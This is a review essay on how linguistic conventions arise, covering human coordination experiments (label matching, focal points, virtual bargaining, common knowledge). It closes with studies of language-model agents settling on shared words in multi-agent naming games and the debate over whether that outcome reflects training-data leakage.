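Boaz Keysar accepts that people can reason about what a partner knows, but he thinks they usually interpret a remark from their own perspective first and take the speaker's into account only with effort. In his experiments with Barr, listeners considered objects unknown to the speaker even when they believed that the speaker was mistaken about what those objects were.

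Barr and Keysar (2002) found that people expected a new partner to use the name they had settled on with an earlier one, although the new partner hadn't been there. Behnel and colleagues infer that each person in a pact may simply have formed a habit of calling the thing by that name, and that the two habits may happen to match without any real agreement between the two people.

The apparent conflict with Metzing and Brennan may arise because the experiments tested different situations. Barr and Keysar studied a new partner using an old name, while Metzing and Brennan studied an old partner using a new name. A listener could expect the old name from everyone and still expect it most strongly from the person who has been using it.

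Barr himself cites studies in which common ground partly guided what people said and understood, but he argues that people who hold the right beliefs about common ground may still fail to use them. *A model of rational interlocutors* adds a 1987 finding by Ellen Isaacs and Clark that speakers adjust their descriptions to what they think the listener knows. So the evidence doesn't support the extreme versions of either view, and the important question is how much a partner's identity changes people's choices.

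Behnel and colleagues tested this in an experiment where priming, involvement and common ground could vary separately. Each of 86 people overheard a "director" name 15 abstract shapes for a "matcher", who had to find them. Both worked for the experimenters and used plausible but unpopular names, which only about 8 per cent of people had chosen in an earlier survey. Half the overhearers could see the shapes while they listened, and the rest instead counted the "t" sounds they heard. Each overhearer then became the director, playing either with the person who had used the names or with someone new.

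| Overhearer had | Reused the name with a new partner | Reused it with the person who had said it |
|---|---|---|
| only heard the names | 15% | 15% |
| also seen the shapes | 41% | 50% |

People who had only heard the names reused them slightly more often than chance would predict. This doesn't fit well with the idea that hearing a word is enough to make people reuse it, though Pickering and Garrod do expect weaker priming in overhearers, who aren't preparing to speak. People who could work out which shape each name referred to used the names far more often. They used them somewhat more with the person who had said them than with a stranger, but the difference could have been due to chance. Most of the effect therefore carried over to a stranger, which is closer to Barr's prediction than to Clark's.

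### Speech people expect and speech they hear

Speakers can also match how they expect a partner to talk, even before the partner has said anything. Wade and Roberts (2020), in *Linguistic Convergence to Observed Versus Expected Behavior in an Alien-Language Map Task*, cite a New Zealand interviewer of European descent who often ended sentences with "eh" when talking to a Maori man, but not when talking to another person of European descent. The interviewer was matching a stereotype of Maori speech, since the Maori man didn't use "eh" himself.

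Wade and Roberts used an invented language of 14 words to separate expectation from experience. Pairs of people, 108 in all, guided each other around maps by typing messages in the language. One player in each pair was a "Greebit" and learned words containing *p*, such as "nepo" for north. The other was a "Bulbene" and learned the same words with *f*. Only the Greebits knew that Bulbenes might use *f*. The game had three phases, and players believed they had a new partner in each, but the partner was always the same person. The software changed letters in the messages so that the experimenters could control what each player saw.

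| Greebit player's supposed partner | Letter in partner's messages | Share of *f* before seeing any message | Share of *f* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Greebit | *p* | 4% | about the same |
| A Bulbene | *f*, as expected | 15% | 20% |
| A Bulbene | *v*, not expected | 29% | 21% |

Priming can't explain why Greebits used *f* with a supposed Bulbene before that partner had typed a word. The gap between 15 and 29 per cent was unexpected, since the players had received the same information. Wade and Roberts attribute it partly to the order of the phases and partly to an error that put more of the laboratory participants, who matched less, into one group. When a Bulbene unexpectedly used *v*, Greebits adopted it in about 8 per cent of cases, in place of some of their *f*s, but kept using *p* about as often.

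Bulbenes had no warning that Greebits spoke differently, but they used the Greebits' *p* 4 per cent of the time in the first phase and 12 per cent in the third, so they carried something over from one supposed partner to the next. Individuals differed widely, and more than half of the Greebits never used *f*. People who matched more weren't better at guiding each other around the maps.

If matching is automatic, it should be quick. Gastaldon and Calignano (2025), in *Linguistic alignment with an artificial agent*, tested this by reanalysing an experiment by Cirillo and colleagues, in which people named pictures alongside an artificial partner. In one condition the partner gave the category, such as "fruit", instead of the ordinary name. People who matched the category name took longer to respond than people who matched an ordinary name. Gastaldon and Calignano conclude that matching an unusual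 label takes effort and is probably strategic.

The data support only tentative conclusions. People matched a category label only 78 times, compared with 2,862 matches for ordinary names, and a few kinds of picture, such as body parts and musical instruments, produced most of the effect. People were also slow when they gave a category while their partner was using ordinary names, so they may often have said "musical instrument" because they couldn't think of the right word, rather than because of their partner.

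### A separate estimate for each partner

Hawkins and colleagues propose a model in which people estimate both how each partner uses words and how their community uses them. The community estimate is their starting point for anyone new, and they adjust it slightly as they learn about each partner.

The model updates both estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

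P(φ, Θ | D) ∝ P(D | φ) × P(φ | Θ) × P(Θ)

Here D is the learner's observations of one partner, φ is that partner's way of using words, Θ describes how common each way of using words is in the community, and ∝ means "is proportional to". In words, a belief about a partner and a community becomes more credible if a partner of that kind would be likely to speak as this one did, if such partners are common in such a community, and if the belief about the community was plausible to begin with.

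A simplified example uses the woman whose community calls a hare "toma". Suppose she at first thought "toma" and "gavu" equally likely, and has since met eight people whose word is "toma". The simplest form of the model then puts the chance that a new person's word is "gavu" at

(1 + people whose word is "gavu") / (2 + people met) = 1/10.

She now meets a man who says "gavu". Suppose people use their own word nine times in ten and the other word by mistake one time in ten. The probability that his word is "gavu" and he used it is 1/10 × 9/10, and the probability that his word is "toma" and he slipped is 9/10 × 1/10. These are equal, so she should now be 50 per cent sure that his word is "gavu". If he says it again she should be 90 per cent sure, and after a third time 99 per cent, so she can soon use "gavu" with him.

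Her expectation of the next stranger changes much less. The table leaves out slips and compares her with two simpler learners. One counts every word it hears without tracking who said it, and has heard "toma" once from each of the eight people. The other starts from scratch with each person it meets.

| What she hears next | Chance she gives a stranger of saying "gavu" | Learner that ignores identity | Learner that starts afresh |
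|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| One man says "gavu" 20 times | 18% | 70% | 50% |
| Five people each say "gavu" 4 times | 40% | 70% | 50% |

Hawkins and colleagues group Barr's and Steels's agents with the learner that ignores who its partner is. The learner that starts afresh with each partner never learns a community's language. The woman in the first column gives little weight to one man's habit but more when several people share it.

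The same arithmetic helps explain the conflicting experiments on names. If she had met nobody before the man, hearing his word would raise her estimate of the chance that a stranger would use it from 50 to 67 per cent. One partner's word changes the estimate much more when a thing has no established name, as is usually the case with abstract shapes. The people who reused an overheard name with a stranger may have been making a sensible guess.

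The full model infers what each word means to a partner and can give recent exchanges more weight than older ones. Its speakers weigh the chance of being understood against the effort of a longer message. Suppose a speaker thinks each of two names has a 55 per cent chance of meaning the right shape to her listener and a 45 per cent chance of meaning the other shape. If she uses one name, she misleads him 45 per cent of the time. If she uses both, she misleads him only when both mean the wrong shape to him, which happens about 20 per cent of the time. When the two names conflict, the message doesn't help him choose. As he keeps choosing correctly, she becomes surer of each name and can drop one.

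These speakers think about their listeners to a limited depth, whereas Lewis's series has no end. Hawkins and colleagues reproduced the main findings with only a couple of levels of reasoning about the other person.

### Twenty-three groups of four

Hawkins and colleagues compared their model with the two simpler learners, then ran the same kind of game with 92 people in 23 groups of four. Each person played with the other three members one at a time. Partners took turns describing four abstract shapes in a chat window, and both saw after every turn whether the listener had chosen correctly. They went through the shapes four times before changing partners. A coloured icon identified the current partner, and the waiting screen announced each change.

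| | Learner that ignores identity | Learner that starts afresh | Hierarchical model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions when the partner changes | stay short | become long again | become long again | became long again |
| First description for each new partner | already short for the second partner | equally long each time | shorter each time | shorter each time |
| Agreement within a pair after the first change | falls from 99% to 85% | stays high | stays high | no detectable fall |
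| Agreement between people who aren't currently paired | rises | stays near chance | rises | rose |

Changing the settings did not fix the simpler learners' failures. Across a wide range of settings, the learner that ignored partners' identities almost never returned to longer descriptions, and the one that started afresh almost never began with shorter ones.

The experiment is good evidence against a learner that ignores its partner's identity. It is weaker evidence against one that starts afresh with each partner, because such a learner could also use fewer words each time by getting better at describing odd shapes with practice. Hawkins and colleagues reply that practice alone wouldn't explain why each group moved towards similar short descriptions while different groups settled on different ones. However, their measure of agreement was loose, since it counted two descriptions as matching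 if they shared a single meaningful word.

An earlier study by Nicolas Fay and colleagues (2010) found the same gradual change with drawings. In groups of eight, people met each of the other members in turn. With the first few new partners, they went back to more detailed drawings, but later they started with the simplified ones they had used before. Only four groups took part.

### Descriptions before and after a game

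*Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, including Hawkins, 2025) tested whether a pair's shared names are only labels or change how each person sees things. In each of 151 pairs, both people first described 20 abstract shapes alone. The pair then played a five-round describing game with ten other shapes, some of which looked like the first set. Five of the ten appeared in every round, and the other five appeared only once. Finally, the players described the original 20 shapes again, this time for each other but without feedback.

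The researchers turned each description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored the similarity between lists, with 1 meaning identical. Partners' descriptions of similar shapes they had never discussed became more alike, but only by 0.03. People also gave more similar descriptions to shapes that looked more like the ones in the game. These results support the idea that a pact is a shared way of seeing, but only modestly because the change was so small. The gain was only slightly larger for shapes resembling the five that pairs had discussed repeatedly, and the evidence for that difference was mixed. Some of the gain may therefore have come from a common style of describing, picked up from any conversation about the shapes.

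The players wrote the final descriptions for the partner they had just played with, so they might have used other words for a stranger. But Ji and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people's private labels after a conversation still closely matched their partner's. This suggests that a label can become a speaker's own habit, as Keysar's view implies, and not just a word chosen to suit one partner.

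### Does the word reach the next stranger?

Barr's agents use their latest successful word with everyone, but people who can identify their partners lengthen their descriptions for newcomers and adjust to what they expect of a partner's group. People do still carry words over to new partners. Overhearers used a name with a stranger almost as often as with the person who had taught it to them, and members of small groups gradually began new conversations with names that had worked before. The hierarchical model also relies on this carry-over to produce a shared vocabulary, but makes it depend on how many people have used a word and how well established the alternative is.

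Most of these experiments used shapes with no established name, so participants had no convention that a partner's odd habit could override. Barr's example concerns a speaker who already knows what her community says, and Wade and Roberts come closest to testing that case. Greebits who met a Bulbene with the unexpected *v* took up the letter occasionally, but they hardly used it with the next supposed Bulbene. They also began that next conversation with slightly less *f*. One odd partner had made them less sure of what Bulbenes say. These results fit Lewis's account and the hierarchical model better than they fit Barr's agents, though the effect is small and comes from an artificial language.

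Everyone in the groups of four had 16 turns with each partner, so the effect of meeting more partners also cannot be separated from the effect of more practice. Hawkins and colleagues suggest varying how long people spend with each partner. They add that people may generalise differently if they believe their partners belong to a close-knit community than if they believe many are new to the task.

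A learner that ignores identity may still describe people well when they can't identify their partners, as on a motorway or in Centola and Baronchelli's game. Hawkins and colleagues simulated groups of only four, so their results don't show whether learners who distinguish between partners would also agree in populations as large as Barr's.

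## Can people agree on a signal with no history of matching?

Label matching requires a partner who has already used a word, and reinforcement requires an earlier attempt that succeeded or failed. Neither exists on a first attempt, so both mechanisms predict that two people will do no better than chance. If people do better, something other than these two mechanisms must explain it.

### Meeting without a plan

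In the 1950s, Schelling asked students where they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had not arranged a place. Most chose Grand Central Station. Schelling called such a choice a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone, so each person can expect the others to pick it. If more than half the students chose the station, two students picked at random would both have chosen it more than a quarter of the time, even though the city has thousands of places to wait.

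The students shared more than a sense of which landmarks stand out. Sulik and Lupyan point out in *Perspective taking in a novel signaling task* that the students were all at Yale, in New Haven, and that most would have arrived in New York at Grand Central.

Focal points are also less help with signals than with meeting places, because the sender starts from the meaning and the receiver starts from the signal. In one survey, 80 per cent of people answered "money" when given "bank", but fewer than 2 per cent answered "bank" when given "money". Two people who both see "bank" and try to write the same word will therefore probably succeed, but a sender who offers "money" as a clue to "bank" will probably fail. When Sulik and Lupyan had people give one-word clues, the senders mostly chose whatever word the target brought to mind.

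People did better when there were fewer possible meanings. When both players had the same list of five words, such as "bank", "cash", "fund", "wallet" and "profit", receivers found the right word 72 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent when only the sender had the list. Part of the gap is luck, since a blind guess from five words is right one time in five. But some clues were ingenious, such as one sender's "pig" for "bank", which nine out of ten receivers guessed correctly.

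### Bananas and scorpions

In *Instantaneous Conventions*, Misyak, Noguchi and Chater (2016) gave 22 students a signal much more limited than a word. In a computer game, a sender and a receiver looked at the same three boxes from opposite sides. Each box held a banana or a scorpion, and only the sender could see which. The sender could communicate only by placing one or two white tokens on the boxes. The receiver then used one or two axes to open boxes, and the pair tried to collect bananas and avoid scorpions. Shadows on the ground showed how many of each there were, and both players could see them unless a wall blocked the receiver's view. Players changed partners at random on every trial.

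The obvious code is to put a token on a banana. When there was one banana and one token, senders did this at least 95 per cent of the time.

Now suppose there are two bananas and one scorpion, and the sender has one token while the receiver has two axes. A token on a banana leads the receiver to that banana, but the receiver must then choose between two boxes, one of which holds the scorpion. A token on the scorpion lets the receiver get both bananas, provided the receiver understands that this time the token means "not this one". The table shows how often senders marked the scorpion in this scene and in three other two-banana scenes that each differ from it in one respect.

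| Scene | Live game | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| One token, two axes | 91% | 56% |
| Two tokens, two axes | about 2% | 0% |
| One token, two axes, wall hides the shadows | 48% | 23% |
| One token, one axe | 32% | 38% |

Receivers in the live game followed much the same pattern, so one signal had opposite meanings from one trial to the next. The reversed meaning was the most common choice for both senders and receivers the first time the scene came up, and it didn't become significantly more common later.

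Players already had some experience with the game when they first saw the critical scene. Each half mixed two trials of that scene with 30 others, so a player saw about ten other scenes before it on average. But most of that experience was misleading. The four practice trials had a single banana and a single token, so if they taught players anything, it was that a token marks a banana.

The second experiment gave no feedback. Sixteen people placed tokens, and on another day 16 others interpreted them without ever learning what was in the boxes. Receivers adopted the reversed meaning 45 per cent of the time in the critical scene. Since they couldn't tell which code a given sender was using, sender and receiver would both have used the reversed meaning in only about 0.56 × 0.45, or a quarter, of cases. A receiver who ignored the token and opened two boxes at random would find both bananas a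 third of the time. Without feedback, many people thought of the reversed meaning but pairs didn't reliably agree on it, so the live game is much better evidence of agreement.

### The agreement they would have reached

Misyak and Chater had already proposed an explanation for this kind of coordination, called virtual bargaining. According to *Unwritten rules* (Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2014), people do what they would agree to do if they could bargain openly, provided both sides know what the agreement would be.

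In the critical scene, both players can see that there are two bananas, one token and two axes, so if they could talk, they would agree to mark the scorpion. If a wall hides the shadows, the receiver doesn't know how many bananas there are and couldn't settle on that plan, so the sensible agreement is to mark a banana. With one axe, the two codes are equally good because either leads the receiver to one banana, and most senders went back to the ordinary code of marking a banana.

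Misyak and colleagues call this process joint inference, and argue that neither player could have arrived at the code by considering only their own position. If senders had done that, the wall would have made no difference, since they could always see the bananas, but it cut the use of the reversed code by almost half. Senders still marked the scorpion on 48 per cent of the trials with the wall, when the receiver had no good way of knowing what they meant, so many of them were relying on private information. Keysar's work on conversation would predict such lapses.

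Philosophers raise a different objection. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* questions why an imagined bargain should give anyone a reason to act, citing Ronald Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Gilbert's objection to precedent had the same form. This is a good objection to virtual bargaining as a theory of rationality, but a weaker one to the psychological claim, because people may well imagine a bargain and act on it whether or not doing so is justified.

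The theory also requires common knowledge, since both players must know they would reach the imagined agreement, but it makes that requirement easier to meet. Here the players needed only a scene that both could see and a payoff that made one plan clearly better.

### Signs for four rooms

In the banana game, the players already knew that a token was a signal and who was sending it. In *An Experimental Study of the Emergence of Human Communication Systems* (2005), by the psychologist Bruno Galantucci, people had to work this out for themselves.

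Ten pairs played a video game set in four connected rooms, each with a different icon on its floor. The players sat at separate sites, and each saw only the room they were in. They won a round if they ended up in the same room after moving at most once each, which happens half the time by chance. Each pair started with 50 points and had to reach 100. They gained 2 points for a win, lost 4 for a loss, and lost 1 more every minute.

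The players could communicate only with a stylus on a small pad. The pad registered sideways movements, but the trace drifted steadily down the screen and soon faded, so letters, numerals and drawings came out as squiggles.

Nine of the ten pairs reached 100 points, in 76 minutes on average. The fastest took 15 minutes and the slowest more than two and a half hours. One of the nine needed repeated prompting because one player first thought the game was pure luck and later thought the partner was a stooge trying to lose. In a test afterwards, the eight remaining pairs gained an average of 22.5 points in five minutes with the pad and lost 16.5 without it.

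The successful pairs took their signs from three places.

| Source of the signs | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A numbering of the rooms | 3 | one to four lines in quick succession |
| The icons on the floor | 4 | three dashes for the triangle, six for the hexagon |
| The map | 2 | a line at the left or right of the screen |

The signs based on the map showed only how far left or right a player was, so two rooms in the same column had the same sign. Pairs who used these signs still did very well, because each player could work out the other's room from their own position and the layout.

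Six pairs arrived at their signs through what Galantucci calls learning by using. A player sees an unfamiliar sign, wanders into another room and happens to find the partner there. The player then tries the same sign and watches what the partner does. This is close to a combination of label matching and reinforcement, and Galantucci compares it to the alignment that Garrod and his colleagues found in conversation. Five of the six pairs succeeded, taking 111 minutes on average. In the pair that failed, one player used the same sign for the room they were in and the room they were heading for, and ignored the other player's attempts to settle its meaning.

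The other four pairs were much quicker, averaging 32 minutes. They stopped playing for points, walked through the four rooms together and settled on a sign in each. When both players are in a room and one draws something, the other can guess that it refers to the room. Steels programmed his agents with a way of pointing, whereas these players realized they needed one and devised it themselves. The difference in speed is based on very few pairs, and the quicker pairs may have been better at the game.

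Galantucci's results support the simulations more than the banana game does. None of his pairs shared a code from the first round, and most needed trial and error to develop one. But the trials went quickly because players tried signs that their partners had some chance of understanding.

### Whispers and loudspeakers

The psychologist Steven Pinker and his colleagues have tested directly whether people use common knowledge. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues paired people as butchers and bakers. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger one that depended on the butcher making hot dogs. The researchers varied how players learned that hot dogs were worth making that day. Either a messenger told a player the price and, in some conditions, what the other player knew about it, or a loudspeaker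 announced the price to everyone. The Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) gives approximate results for the original study. FORRT's *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2019 replication by Peters and colleagues.

| What a player knew | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| The price | 15% tried to cooperate | 39% |
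| Also that the partner knew it | about 50% | 43% |
| Also that the partner knew that they knew it | about 50% | 55% |
| A loudspeaker announced it to everyone | 85% | 70% |

The order was the same in the replication, but the gap between the first and last rows shrank from about 70 points to 31. Peters and colleagues also excluded 345 people and kept 247, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction looks secure. *Common Knowledge Promotes Cooperation in the Threshold Public Goods Game* reports two larger studies, with 4,111 people in total, in which people were more likely to contribute to a shared fund when the amount the group needed was common knowledge than when it was private.

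People clearly respond to public announcements, and Barr's agents have no equivalent. It is less clear whether people respond because of the endless series of beliefs. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, concede that the earlier experiments don't prove this. Corals use the full moon as a cue to release their eggs and sperm together, without thinking about one another. A loudspeaker might likewise trigger an urge to cooperate without any reasoning about what others believe.

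In their own studies, people judged what fictional characters could justifiably believe. In one, two neighbours either saw a car crash together, or one saw it and the other heard about it privately. When the crash was public, 63 per cent of people thought a belief with 18 layers of "she knows that he knows" was justified, compared with 23 per cent when one neighbour had learned of it in secret. With cartoons of a coffee spill, the figures were 90 per cent for a public event and 18 per cent for a private one. These answers fit Lewis's idea that people have reason to believe every level without thinking through each one. But the participants were judging characters in a story, so the studies don't show that people reason this way when they have to coordinate.

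Other experiments suggest that a few levels of shared knowledge are often enough, or that people can't tell them from common knowledge. Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2013), in *You better play 7*, had pairs choose numbers from 1 to 7. Two 7s earned each player 13 points and two 1s earned each 7, but a player who chose 7 against a 1 earned only 1. Advice to play 7 helped even at the lowest level of shared knowledge, at which both players know of the advice but may not know that the other does. Under some conditions, pairs did better with one further level of knowledge than with common knowledge, which the researchers hadn't expected. The payoffs help explain why so little shared knowledge was enough. If a partner will play either 7 or 1, then 7 is the better choice when the partner is more than 50% likely to play it.

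Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, built a game in which the most rewarding choice is safe only if a certain fact is common knowledge, which it can never become. Most of their 802 participants made that choice after only a few levels of shared knowledge. They said they were about as certain as if they had common knowledge, and they received heavy penalties. Thomas and colleagues had told their participants who knew what, but these players had to work it out themselves, as people usually do.

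None of this shows that a convention needs common knowledge to arise. Even in the original butcher and baker game, about half the players cooperated without it. That game also tested whether players would risk a plan that everyone could see was the best one, whereas a population choosing between "toma" and "gavu" has no best plan to announce and has many conversations in which to settle on one word. The baboons came to share a colour ranking without any announcement, and *Human and nonhuman norms* finds no evidence that nonhuman animals can reason about beliefs about beliefs.

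### What the players brought with them

A defender of the simulations can reply that none of these people started from nothing. The students in the banana game all spoke good English and had spent years ticking, circling and pointing at things they wanted. Two of Galantucci's pairs numbered the rooms from left to right and top to bottom, the order in which English speakers read. "Pig" is a clue to "bank" only for someone who has heard of a piggy bank, and the butcher and the baker already knew what a loudspeaker is for. On this view, people acquired their language, their culture and even their habits of inference through earlier matching, so they had a long history of it before the first laboratory trial.

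Nick Chater, who helped develop virtual bargaining, accepts part of this. In *How could we make a social robot?* (2023), he compares the process to case law, in which past agreements shape each new one, which then sets a precedent. He also notes the threat of circularity that Russell mocked with his parliament of speechless elders, and concludes that the bargaining has to take place in people's heads.

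The reply works well for Grand Central Station and most of Galantucci's signs, but less well for the reversed token. Going by whatever they had learned about tokens, the players would have used one to mark a banana, but they dropped that rule as soon as the scene made another one better. An agent that only stores links between signals and meanings, as Steels's and Barr's agents do, can't switch rules this way, however long its history. Giving it a separate set of links for every scene wouldn't help, because it would have no experience of a new scene and would have to guess.

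The defender therefore has to say that matching taught people something more general, such as the habit of asking what a sensible partner would mean. That may be true, but the simulations can't be evidence for it, because no agent in them learns such a habit.

Meetings between strangers from different cultures are a harder test of the reply. Misyak and colleagues recall that when James Cook landed in Tierra del Fuego, two islanders held up large sticks and threw them aside. Cook took this as a sign of peace, and the two sides were soon exchanging gifts. They shared no language and few customs, though both knew that a stick could hurt someone. This is a single anecdote, but a laboratory version would be easy to design. Pairs from two communities with no common language could play the banana game. If they reversed the token as readily as the Warwick students did, shared culture would be an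 unlikely explanation.

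## Do language models form conventions by matching each other?

A language model is a program trained to predict text. Its training text is full of human culture, so it starts its first game with at least as much history as the students in the banana game. Experimenters have more control over a model than over people. They can have copies of it play one another, so that both partners have exactly the same background, or pair it with a person whose background is very different. They also decide how much of the game it remembers by choosing what to put in the prompt, the text it responds to.

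### Twenty-four copies and ten letters

Ashery and colleagues adapted Centola and Baronchelli's face-naming game for groups of 24 agents, all copies of one model. In each interaction, two randomly drawn agents each picked one of ten letters, which the prompt listed in a new order every time. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they differed. Each agent saw its last five interactions in the prompt and had to say which letter "Player 1" should choose to earn the most points. The prompt described a 100-round game with a single Player 2 and did not mention a group or a change of partners.

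Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents settled on one letter by about round 15. Groups of Llama 2 agents, the oldest of the four models, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, in about as many rounds, and so did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

Some letters became the convention much more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. All ten letters were equally good, so each should have become the convention in about a tenth of the runs. Individual preferences explain part of the difference. When agents with no memory could choose from the whole alphabet, they mostly chose A, and their groups settled on A. But when the list was ten letters without A, individual Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents showed no detectable preference, and their groups still favoured certain letters.

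### Copying the last partner

To find the source of the favouritism, Ashery and colleagues examined an agent's first few choices. They offered Llama 3.1 only two letters, Q and M, and it first chose each about half the time. After one interaction, it repeated its letter 99.4 per cent of the time if the letter had matched, and switched 97.3 per cent of the time if it had not.

With two letters, this amounts to copying the partner, because after a mismatch the partner's letter is the only other one. As in Centola and Baronchelli's game, agents that always copied would only swap letters and never agree, so the outcome depends on how agents use longer histories. The table shows what Llama 3.1 did after two interactions when the second was a mismatch.

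| First interaction | Second interaction | Chance of copying the last partner |
|---|---|---|
| Chose Q, partner chose M | Chose M, partner chose Q | 45% |
| Chose M, partner chose Q | Chose Q, partner chose M | 85% |
| Both chose M | Chose M, partner chose Q | 84% |
| Both chose Q | Chose Q, partner chose M | 94% |

The first two rows describe the same history with the letters exchanged, and so do the last two. An agent that treated the letters alike would respond the same way to both rows in each pair. Llama 3.1 had no preference between the letters at the start, but it switched to M more readily than to Q. By the third interaction, agents chose M 56 per cent of the time. They then encountered M more often with new partners, which made M more likely to match again.

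The last two rows also show that agents usually dropped a letter they had already matched on as soon as one partner used the other letter.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested directly whether models follow their partners or their rewards. They fitted two rules to the choices Gemini 2.0 Flash made in games with 16 agents. Under fictitious play, an agent assumes the next partner will behave as recent partners have and picks the best reply. Under reward learning, it picks the letter with the highest average reward so far, counting untried letters as 0.

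Suppose an agent has chosen P five times, and its partners chose P, P, J, J and J. Under fictitious play, J is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 and P is worth 10, so the agent should switch to J. Under reward learning, P is also worth 10, its average payoff, but J is worth 0 because the agent has never chosen it, so the agent should stay with P. Fictitious play fitted the models' choices better than reward learning did at every memory length.

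Mehdizadeh and Hilbert take this as evidence that the models act on beliefs about their partners. But the rule only counts partners' past choices, so an agent that copied the majority choice without expecting anything would behave the same way. The finding supports label matching over reinforcement more strongly than it supports expectations of the kind Lewis described. The prompt also encouraged this behavior by asking which letter was "most likely to result in a success", in effect asking the models to predict their partner.

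### Was the agreement built in?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) make two criticisms of the claim that Ashery's groups formed conventions spontaneously.

The first concerns a rule in the simulation code that makes agents drop their other words when they match, as in the minimal naming game. Barrie and Törnberg argue that this favours the word that matched, so it is trivial that the model chooses that word again. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the original team defends the rule as a standard part of the naming game and adds that the hard question is how pairs that have agreed on different words ever reach a common one.

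That is a fair description of the problem, but it doesn't show that the models contributed anything beyond the rule. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's later experiments are a better answer. Their agents kept a record of recent interactions and deleted only the oldest entry, whether or not it had been a success. Groups with short memories and well-mixed networks still came very close to complete agreement, so agreement doesn't depend on the rule.

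The second criticism is that the models' training may already cover how such games go. Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. The models were less good at predicting convergence, though many managed it. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that groups of models may only be reproducing what they learned about such games from their training text.

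Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that the models misunderstood the game. When they asked each model whether it faced one player or a population, every answer was one player. The published work on naming games is mostly about populations, so the models didn't seem to be recalling it. The recommended move would also have prevented agreement, because if every agent had kept its first successful letter, different pairs would have settled permanently on different letters.

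The team also points to its attempts to overturn an agreement by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to convert the rest ranged from 2 per cent of the group, for Llama 3 when it had settled on its less favoured letter, to 67 per cent, for Llama 2 when it had settled on its more favoured one. Llama 3.1 groups left their less favoured letter without any such agents. Models that simply stuck to a winning choice would not have behaved this way.

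These replies rule out the idea that the models were reproducing an outcome they already knew, since the models could not have learned in training which letter would win. But the replies do not answer a weaker version of the criticism. The models probably did learn from text to repeat a success and to follow a partner after a failure, and the experiment recorded those habits.

The experiment adds little to the possibility claim, because the models' training text almost certainly discusses Lewis and Schelling. Barr's networks are a much cleaner test. The experiment does show that language models' knowledge of how to play with one partner can produce agreement across a group that no agent knows about.

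The agents in the experiment had a reason to match one another. Anagnou and Salge, in *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), note that the prompt supplied the points and told the agents to maximise them. The experiment therefore can't show whether models would try to match one another without being rewarded for it.

### Large groups always choose the same word

If small biases in how agents react can steer a group, the size of the group should matter. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, tested this with eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his", in place of letters. Calling a language model for every choice would have been too expensive in large groups, so they worked out each model's behaviour in advance. An interaction between two agents with two words can go four ways. An agent that remembers up to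 five interactions can therefore be in

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

states of memory. The researchers recorded how likely the model was to choose each word in each state, and simulated agents then looked up these probabilities.

Playing together in groups of 24 sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference they lacked. Single Llama 3.1 agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Single agents had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his" across models, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

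As groups grew, the favoured word won more often, until it won every time. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63 per cent in the smallest groups shown to 100 per cent in the largest. Two agents were enough to make the result certain for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall", while Qwen needed about 10,000 for "Black" and "White". In a few cases, such as Llama 3.1 with "old" and "young", large groups didn't agree at all.

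In a small group, a few lucky early matches can put either word ahead for good. In a large group, the luck of separate pairs mostly cancels out, so the slight bias they all share makes the outcome almost certain. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 52 per cent of the time gives a majority of heads in about 66 per cent of series of 101 tosses, but in more than 99.9 per cent of series of 10,000. The minimal naming game has no such bias, so any word can win however large the population is.

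### Is a predictable winner still arbitrary?

Anagnou and Salge count a shared behaviour as a norm only if similar communities, starting from similar conditions, can end up with different ones. Ashery's groups of 24 pass this test weakly, because several letters won but not equally often. Flint's groups fail it once they are large enough. Anagnou and Salge compare them to high-speed traders, who constantly influence one another but race towards the same limit in every market.

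Lewis instead asked whether another regularity would have served as well if everyone had followed it, regardless of how likely it was to win. Keeping to the right would still be a convention even if it had been bound to prevail. A group that used "his" would earn the same number of points as one that used "her".

But Lewis also required that people would have kept to the alternative, and the models differ on this. Flint and colleagues analysed what an extremely large group would do if it started out agreed on one word. In some cases both words were stable, so the group would keep whichever it had. The winner in these cases is predictable, but it is still a convention in Lewis's sense. In other cases only the favoured word was stable. Even if everyone was using the other word, a few stray choices were enough to start the group drifting away from it. The losing word then lacks the second mark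 of a convention, because it doesn't maintain itself, and the favoured word has no stable alternative.

Philosophers who treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree could say that the choice between "African" and "White" becomes less arbitrary as the group grows, without specifying when it stops being arbitrary. On their view, the share of runs in which each word becomes the convention is a rough measure of how arbitrary the choice is.

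Human groups may also reach predictable outcomes. Guilbeault's larger groups tended to arrive at similar categories, but nobody has run a naming game with people often enough, or in large enough groups, to find out whether their favourite names would also become certain to win.

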